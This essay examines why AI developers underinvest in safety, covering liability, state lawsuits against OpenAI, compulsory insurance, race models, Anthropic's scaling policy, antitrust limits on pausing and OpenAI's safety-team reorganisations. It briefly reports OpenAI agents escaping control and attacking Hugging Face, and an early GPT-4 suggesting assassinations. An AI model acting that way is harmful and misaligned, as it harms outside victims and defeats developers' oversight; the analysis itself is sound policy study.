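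Guest and colleagues suggest licences, so that a regulator can block a release that benefits only the developer. They also discuss a "windfall clause", under which developers would share out profits above a very high threshold. If such a clause left the invented company with $10 billion of its $30 billion, the company would delay release until the risk was below 1%, and the valley would be narrower. Tighter control of model weights and of the largest computing clusters would leave fewer organisations able to make a reckless release. Guest and colleagues expect that, with measures like these, work on making AI systems act as their developers intend (alignment) would do much more good than harm.

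### How safety can pay

Plenty of safety work earns money. Guest and colleagues point out that aligned models are also more useful, so companies have strong reasons to fund alignment without help from charities or governments. In Tsoy's model, the provider can also charge more for a safer product.

A more useful model can be less safe, however. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only later to refuse harmful requests. When a tester of the early version posed as an anti-AI radical, the model generated a suggestion to assassinate leading AI figures, with names and reasons. OpenAI never planned to release that version. It also had commercial reasons to train the model to refuse, since few businesses want a chatbot that recommends murder. The commercial incentive is weaker when a model helps a criminal who is discreet, because this would embarrass those businesses much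 less.

Developers can also improve their reputation through work that only appears to make AI safer. Guest and colleagues call this "safety-washing" and note that it may be easier or cheaper than reducing the risk. Customers and investors who can't tell the difference will pay as much for safety-washing as for work that reduces risk.

Skilled staff are another source of pressure, because they are expensive to replace and can leave a company they consider reckless or refuse to join it. Current and former OpenAI employees have warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026. Unlike most customers, employees may care as much about strangers as about the people who use the product. But many also own shares in the company,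 so caution can cost them money.

Companies have already done some safety work that mainly protects the general public. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most such risk management was voluntary, and few customers would have noticed if the safeguards were missing. If companies act only for profit, they must have added the safeguards because they feared scandal, lawsuits or regulation, but sincere concern would explain the decision equally well.

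### Suing OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they claim that OpenAI broke consumer law by marketing ChatGPT and related products as safe.

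The states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt or kill themselves or others (Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026)). They want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product, and some also want limits on self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)).

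There are signs that this kind of pressure works. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June for negligence, deceptive practices and breaches of product liability law. In August OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. This timing is consistent with lawsuits giving companies a financial reason to invest in safety, though worried parents and bad publicity could also have prompted the change. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the protections didn't work as intended.

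OpenAI also had Meta's example to consider. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media and promised stronger protections for children. A settlement of that size would cost the hypothetical trillion-dollar company more than the $10 billion it would expect to lose from a 1% chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe. A profit-seeking company would therefore put teenagers' safety first, even though the catastrophe's expected cost to society is $200 billion.

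Lawsuits about deception can lead a company to promise less rather than do more, because they penalize it for failing to do what it promised. Negligence and product liability claims, like some of Florida's, don't depend in the same way on what the company has advertised.

The law can also cover harm to strangers. Thirteen days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states demanded an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The eight states' lawsuits also mention danger to the wider public from rogue AI agents. California went further on 16 November by suing OpenAI over the break-in itself. The state calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to take away any profits from the practices the state considers risky (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the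 Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California's complaint makes the externality argument that businesses, governments and ordinary people shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. According to the California Attorney General, hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published detailed reports on the break-in and strengthened its safeguards.

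The courts have yet to test these accusations. If the states win, the judgment-proof problem could still limit the effect. The day after the eight states sued, the headline of *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), on the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, raised the possibility of bankruptcy. A settlement like Meta's would be only about 2% of OpenAI's valuation, but a high valuation doesn't help a company pay a settlement unless investors keep supplying cash. California also named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, but this may not add much to what the states could collect, since a judgment large enough to ruin the company would also wipe out most of the foundation's wealth.

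### The case for compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance is a standard remedy for judgment-proof companies. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster charges a premium that reflects the risk, so the developer pays for the risk now instead of escaping liability through bankruptcy later. If safer developers pay lower premiums, safety work saves them money every year, even if no disaster happens.

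How well this works depends on the size of the developer and the policy. Suppose the law requires $100 billion of coverage, and the chance of a catastrophe is again 1%. A fair premium would be $1 billion, and halving the risk would save the developer $500 million.

| Developer's worth | Gain from halving the risk, without insurance | Gain with $100 billion of compulsory cover |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $505 million |
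| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $5.5 billion |

The small developer's incentive to be careful grows about a hundredfold, though it may have to close if it can't afford the premium. The large developer's incentive grows by a tenth and is still far below the $100 billion that society would gain. Compulsory insurance therefore works better for curbing recklessness in small developers than in OpenAI or Google. Insurance for the full $20 trillion would fix the incentive, but no insurer could pay such a claim.

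Shavell found that compulsory insurance works well when insurers can observe how careful their clients are and set premiums to match. If they can't, insurance may make clients less careful, because the insurer will pay for accidents. Insurers usually judge risk from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. They could require audits instead, but audits only help if the auditors know what to look for.

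Nuclear power offers a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of American nuclear plants must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage. The act also caps the industry's liability, so the public still carries the risk of damage above the cap.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, while the company still has money to pay. If one in a thousand such accidents led to $20 trillion in harm, the extra damages for each would be $20 billion. But a court would have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand figure, and experts disagree widely about such risks.

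### Harm that nobody can trace

Customers, courts and insurers can respond only to harm they can connect to a company. A parent whose child took advice from ChatGPT knows which product the child used, and there may be a record of the conversation. Hugging Face was a single identifiable victim, though not OpenAI's customer in this matter, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible.

If a criminal uses AI to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital may never find out which model the criminal used. To win an ordinary American civil case, it must show that a particular company more likely than not caused the harm. If five companies' similar models are equally likely to have been used, the probability for each company is 20%, and none of them pays. Insurers then have no claim to justify charging the developer a higher premium, and its customers have no reason to leave.

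Damages are also hard to recover when harm is spread thinly over many people. Someone who loses $20 to an AI-assisted scam won't hire a lawyer. Attorneys general and class-action lawyers can combine a million such losses into a $20 million case, but they still have to prove where the harm came from.

Even perfect tracing wouldn't make a developer pay for most broad safety work. If a criminal attacks the hospital with a rival's model, the hospital can't sue the developer for failing to fund backups. The law rarely requires a company to protect strangers from a danger it didn't create. The developer's financial reasons to help are mostly goodwill and the hope of winning customers.

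## Is competition a separate cause from profit?

A developer with no interest in money could still neglect safety if it wanted to be the first to build powerful AI. Its leaders might fear what a rival would do with the technology, or want the credit for building it. Either way, time spent on precautions gives rivals a chance to overtake them.

Real companies compete and seek profit at the same time, so their behaviour rarely shows which motive is responsible. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and sees a contest for market share and investors' money. A mathematical model can separate the two motives by leaving money out.

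### A race without money

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

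A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. None of these payoffs is money, so even a charity would have an enmity close to 1 if it were convinced that its rivals would use AI to impose a dictatorship.

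Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.1, both teams know this, and enmity is 1. If both took every precaution, A would win with a score of 0.5 to B's 0.1, with no risk of disaster. But B could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.6, which would give it nearly a 60% chance of success instead of a payoff of zero. A would then have to cut its own safety, B would cut further, and so on. The undercutting stops when A's safety reaches 0.4, because B could then win only by dropping every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster.

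A still wins, as it would have if both teams had been careful, but the chance of disaster is now 60%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, A's safety level would be 0.8 and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk across all the capabilities that could be randomly assigned. The table uses their formulas with µ set to 2.

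| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When nobody knows anyone's capability, cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by about half a point, however many rivals it has. The cut does harm only if that team wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five, so a team with more rivals has less reason to be careful. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With µ, the relative importance of capability, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because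 the winner of a larger field is more likely to be capable enough to win while taking precautions.

Information about the teams' capabilities also tends to increase the risk, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to cut corners on safety.

Racing leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's average payoff in this model. With two fully informed teams and an enmity of 1, each team averages 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both took every precaution. Both would gain from agreeing to take every precaution, but B would be tempted to break the agreement.

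The model exaggerates some features of the real race. It assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, whereas real developers release similar systems months apart and keep competing. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some alignment work makes an AI more useful. Finally, it covers only the safety of a team's own AI. Engineers who spend a month repairing hospital software slow their company down without making its next AI any safer, so a team that cared only about winning would have even less reason to do this broader work than to make its own AI safe.

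### Who pays for a shared defence?

Rivals can also underinvest by waiting for one another to pay. Suppose a programme to repair widely used free software costs $100 million and is worth $30 million to each of five developers. A developer that paid alone would lose $70 million, so none does. If all five split the bill equally, each would pay $20 million and come out $10 million ahead.

Each developer would still prefer to free-ride, letting the other four pay. Those four would pay $25 million each and gain $5 million, while the fifth would get the full $30 million without paying. If a second developer dropped out, the remaining three would each have to pay $33 million for something worth $30 million, so the programme would collapse. Conditional pledges can help, because once only four developers are willing to pay, each knows that leaving would end the programme and cost it $5 million.

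If one profit-seeking company owned all five developers, it would receive the whole $150 million benefit and would be willing to pay the $100 million. It would have the same profit motive as the five separate companies, so the work goes undone because they are separate. This problem differs from a company not counting the harm it does to outsiders, because here the developers fail to do something that would benefit even them.

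Free-riding is worse in a race because a developer that pays alone gives its rivals a safer environment while they keep their own money and staff for their next models. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is evidence that rivals can overcome the problem, but it is only about a tenth the size of this imaginary programme.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer changing its safety policy because of its rivals. In September 2023 it first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic couldn't implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. PC Gamer quotes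 the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, according to the law firm Cravath (2026), Anthropic no longer promises to delay potentially dangerous research and development on its own if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Whether the company must delay such work therefore now depends partly on its rivals' progress. The policy also contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

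Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns.

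Anthropic's argument holds only in some races. If team A withdraws from the two-team race above, B has no rival left and can take every precaution, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to zero. But if the race also includes a team C with a capability of 1.0, A's withdrawal leaves B only 0.1 ahead of C, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%. A lone pause is therefore most dangerous when the remaining developers are closely matched. Cotra describes the three leading developers as within a few months of one another, which suggests that Anthropic's worry is reasonable.

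A company that simply wanted to keep selling better models would make the same argument. Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly at the time, and a pause could have ended that growth. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe the company broke its commitments and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. This distrust also affects competition, because rivals are less likely to slow down in return for a promise they expect the other side to rewrite.

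### Pacing the frontier

Four months later, in June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI that designs its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The company wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet, and wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so deliberately (Fortune, 2026).

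Amodei's essay of 12 September turned the idea into a plan with three steps, which depend on different people.

| Step | Who has to act | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with access like that of employees | Each company can do this alone | Anthropic began in October |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Leading companies in democratic countries, with government support | Proposals for shared limits and for legislation |
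| Coordination with authoritarian countries | Governments, including China's | US steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China |

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that in a coordinated slowdown, developers would gain time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. That makes the proposal attractive to any company, especially one in the lead, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. But a developer that feared only its rivals would make the same proposal, so we can't tell from it whether profit or competition matters more to Anthropic.

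Competition has affected even the step that Anthropic could take alone. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had started work inside the company. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may be good for safety, since teams in the race model usually take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. But it means the public has to take METR's word for much of what it found.

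In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He instead outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would govern the pace of the most advanced AI more generally. Anthropic has taken some first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

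The second essay also argues that competition can improve safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over. He writes that almost every time a few recruits have done so, those companies have become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" could spread any precaution that attracts staff or customers, but it helps less with precautions that make a company lose its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to set the example, and that this encourages others to race as well.

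### Would some developers race anyway?

The case for coordination assumes that developers would slow down if their rivals did. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, rejected this assumption in the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He argues that too many people in AI don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or are willing to take them. If Anthropic withdrew, he says, they would celebrate their better chance of winning and hire the people who wanted to stay at the frontier. He thinks progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

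The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) makes the disagreement more precise. Two players who are always careful earn 59 points each. Two who are always reckless earn 68 each if they avoid disaster, and nothing if they don't. A reckless player facing a careful one earns 121.6 if there is no disaster, while the careful player earns 5.4. The right choice depends on how likely recklessness is to end in disaster.

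| Chance of disaster | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Below about 13% | Both race, and both do better on average than if they had both been careful |
| 13% to 51.5% | Both race, although both would do better if they were careful |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| Above 92.1% | Both are careful |

An agreement would help the players in the two middle ranges. Karnofsky is describing people in the first row when he imagines someone who accepts a 10% chance of destroying the world for the chance to build the most successful business ever. At 10%, reckless players in this game average 61 points, slightly more than careful ones, so they would turn down an agreement. The exact thresholds come from invented payoffs, but in general, two developers facing the same rivals can disagree about slowing down because they disagree about the danger. The players' scores also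 leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

Events in 2026 count against Karnofsky's view, at least for the largest American developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals in Amodei's first pacing essay on the day it appeared (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The July letter also mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Altman had already said that OpenAI might have to pace its work to give society time to prepare, and the Hugging Face break-in had led OpenAI to pause its training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

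But a chief executive who wanted to race could safely endorse a slowdown in public, because it might never happen. Karnofsky's argument is also stronger for developers outside this group. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a long pause by four American companies would let others catch up unless they slowed down too. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through marriage to one of its founders, and this argument makes it easier to justify working there. But Karnofsky also concludes that AI can't be made very safe unless everyone has to follow the same rules. If that is right, competition still pushes cautious developers to do less, and a voluntary agreement among them won't be enough to stop it.

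### The law against agreeing to slow down

Companies that want to slow down together also have to consider antitrust law, which protects competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means they accept no justification for them. These usually include agreements to limit output, and Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

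Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

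The features that make a pause work also make it harder to defend in court. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge, but no company can rely on the others. A formal deal with inspections and penalties solves that problem but gives a plaintiff clear evidence of an agreement between competitors. Felstead considers it legally safer for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, although one company's failed test could still halt another's work.

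The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them, alleging that an illegal agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since suggested a similar approach, in which developers individually adopt common limits. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to do useful tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that later training can make a model more capable without changing its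 pretraining loss. A court might also see matching limits as an agreement, since the subscribers' case already relies on public statements that executives made on the same day.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one attempt to grant it. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (protecting themselves from new competitors), according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The suspicion is understandable, because a cartel would also like permission to restrict output. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for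 joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at certain thresholds, because companies that stop to obey a law aren't conspiring.

Antitrust law can explain why developers haven't signed a joint pause, but it doesn't explain well why they spend so little on other people's safety. A developer can pay software maintainers or fund a hospital's backups without a rival's agreement. Even a joint fund for that work wouldn't restrict anyone's output, so courts would probably judge it under the more lenient rule of reason.

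### How nuclear operators police one another

American nuclear operators cooperate on safety without limiting what they sell. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them among the operators' chief executives, so a bad grade embarrasses an executive in front of the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

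The political scientist Joseph Rees called nuclear plant operators "hostages of each other" in his 1994 book of that name, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. AI developers may be in a similar position. Amodei urged every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic could be the start of a shared inspection system.

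But nuclear operators had less to lose by being open. In INPO's early years most of them were regional monopolies, so a company in Pennsylvania could explain its mistakes to one in Georgia without losing customers. AI developers sell to the same customers, and Anthropic's redactions show how much they want to keep from one another. INPO was also backed by a regulator that could shut down plants, whereas no outside evaluator can shut down an AI developer. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the company's management, and its top executives left the following year.

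INPO inspects its members' own plants. A similar institute for AI could make careless developers improve their products, which would protect the public from more than one company's models. But it would not fund protections outside those companies, so a hospital would still have to find someone to pay for its backups.

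## What happens to safety work when roles inside a company change?

An AI developer with money to spare and no fear of its rivals might still not pay for a hospital's backups, because nobody on its staff has the job of deciding whether to. What a company does depends on its employees' duties, budgets and bosses. When managers change these, some safety work can stop even though nobody in the company has turned against it.

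### Owners, bonuses and deadlines

Work needs a named person who gets the blame if it isn't done. Suppose a developer has one team for biological risks and another for cyber risks, and its new model turns out to be good at breaking into the computers that run laboratory equipment. Each team may think the problem belongs to the other, so the company can miss the danger even though both teams do their own jobs well. Reorganisations tend to create gaps like this because a new manager takes over the listed duties but not the half-finished projects and informal promises that the previous manager kept track of.

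Someone responsible for a task can also neglect it because another task is easier to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employee has two tasks and the employer rewards the measurable one, the employee shifts some effort to it from the other. In one of their examples, schools pay teachers according to test scores, and teachers may then spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

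The same thing can happen to an engineer who divides a 40-hour week between getting a model ready to ship and looking for ways it could hurt people. Suppose the engineer enjoys both tasks, but each gets duller with time. The first hour on either is worth $50 in satisfaction, and each further hour is worth $2 less. With no bonus, the engineer spends 20 hours on each. If the company then pays a bonus for every hour of work on the launch, the engineer moves time from safety to shipping until the last hour on each task is worth the same, counting the bonus.

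| Bonus per hour of shipping work | Hours on shipping | Hours on safety |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 |
| $20 | 25 | 15 |
| $40 | 30 | 10 |
| $80 | 40 | 0 |

The engineer cares about safety as much as before, and no manager has said to stop working on it. A promotion or public praise has the same effect as a cash bonus.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if an important task is hard to measure, paying a flat salary may be better than offering a bonus for the work that is easy to measure. They also suggested giving the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable ones to another. A bonus for shipping products then can't draw anyone away from safety work. Both remedies assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems fair for people who choose a career in AI safety.

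Safety testers' authority to block a launch matters most when time is short. Suppose a test for dangerous abilities takes 21 days, the launch is 7 days away, and each day of delay would cost $5 million in sales. By launch day the testers will have a third of their results. If they can only advise, they have to ask the chief executive to give up $70 million because of what the rest of the test might find. If they can block the launch, the product team has to explain why the other two weeks of testing don't matter. The evidence is the same, but doubt favours launching when the testers can only advise, and waiting when they can block the launch. If the launch were 30 days away, the testers would have time to finish with or without a veto, and the veto would matter only if they found something.

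### Why work for outsiders is easier to lose

Broad safety work is more exposed than product safety to all three problems. Every product has a manager, a launch date and someone who has to sign its safety report, but nobody at the company is assigned to protect a hospital that doesn't use the product.

The results are also harder to measure. Engineers can track from month to month how often a model refuses to help with an attack, but they can't count the attacks that a hospital didn't suffer or work out which developer deserves the credit.

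Even a veto doesn't help much, because it can only stop the company from doing something. Projects like funding a hospital's backups need a budget and staff.

Broad safety work does better when it is tied to a product. OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Glasswing both give outsiders access to a model, so each has users to count and managers who want it to succeed. The three mechanisms should therefore lead to the same spending pattern as the profit motive, in which a company gives far more in credits for its own models than in cash for anything else.

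### What ethics and safety staff say about their jobs

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with technology company workers whose task was to bring AI ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get ethics taken seriously in companies centred on product launches, and to express it in the metrics those companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from the knowledge and relationships they relied on. Those who raised problems also took a personal risk.

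For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. The practitioners commonly complained that nobody was accountable for responsible AI work, that incentives discouraged it and that decision-makers reacted only to outside pressure. David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 for *It's about power* (2023). They found that even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their ethical concerns, partly because of their companies' incentives and partly because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs.

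These studies make the mechanisms more credible, since people in different companies described the same problems without being asked to test a theory about AI developers. But the samples are small, and people with a grievance may be more willing to give an interview. Most of the interviewees worked on matters such as fairness and privacy. None of the studies compares companies whose ethics staff can block a launch with companies whose staff can't, so they don't show how much that authority would help.

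### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

OpenAI's reorganisations are the best documented. By the end of 2023 it had replaced its trust and safety division with three teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Preparedness assessed the models' risks, and Superalignment was meant to work out how to align AI that surpasses humans.

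OpenAI announced its Superalignment effort in July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company set a four-year deadline and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the effort over that period. It also called work on the safety of other developers' models "an important part" of the effort. Superalignment therefore had a broad safety task, although its research would also have helped OpenAI control its own future models.

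The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*).

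*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never came close to getting that 20%. The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for more. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

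Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how one reads it. Spread evenly, 20% over four years is 5% a year, so the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% would be less than half of what the team was due in its first year. But one of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and that it could even have meant 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth, which would fit the New Yorker's figure. Other teams' use might also count, because OpenAI had promised the computing to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute. Neither of these more lenient readings is very convincing, because managers were refusing requests from the company's main team on the problem, and closed that team with more than three years to go.

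Accounts from Kahn's sources suggest that internal roles contributed to the team's shortage of computing. In these accounts, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing. He lost that influence after voting to fire Altman in November 2023, and five sources said the team's difficulties then got worse. Competition and OpenAI's desire for revenue had presumably changed little in those few weeks, but the team had lost its advocate. A sixth source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start. If so, profit or competition may explain the shortage, and Sutskever's loss of influence may explain only why it got worse.

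Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by promising to "keep elevating" safety work. They described a plan with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. The plan reflects a reasonable view of how to make AI safe, but it also favours safety work that produces results before the next launch.

### Work that changed hands twice

In October 2024 OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, the team whose job came closest to broad safety work. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the team worked on policies to help both the company and society at large. Its leader, Miles Brundage, wrote when he left that neither the world nor any leading developer was ready for AI as capable as people, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree.

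Brundage left because he wanted more independence and found the company's limits on what he could publish too tight, though he thought some limits reasonable. OpenAI offered to support his work outside the company. In a message to staff, reproduced by the newsletter Obsolete, Brundage said the economic researchers would report to OpenAI's new chief economist, the other staff would join various teams, and some projects would pass to a new team called Mission Alignment.

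OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Platformer describes the team as promoting OpenAI's mission of making sure AI benefits everyone, but Ropek's (2026) *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* quotes a company description about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". If Platformer's description is right, closing the team may have reduced safety work only slightly. OpenAI called the change routine and said the staff would do similar work elsewhere, but it didn't say where, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*.

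Achiam, who had led the team, became chief futurist and studied how AI would change the world. He resigned in July 2026, days before the head of safety systems announced that he was leaving too (Gizmodo). In 21 months, the projects that Brundage handed to Achiam lost their first team, their second team and then Achiam himself. Some may have been finished, and others may be thriving in a team that OpenAI hasn't named. But outsiders would no longer know whom to ask about them, and many people inside the company may not know either.

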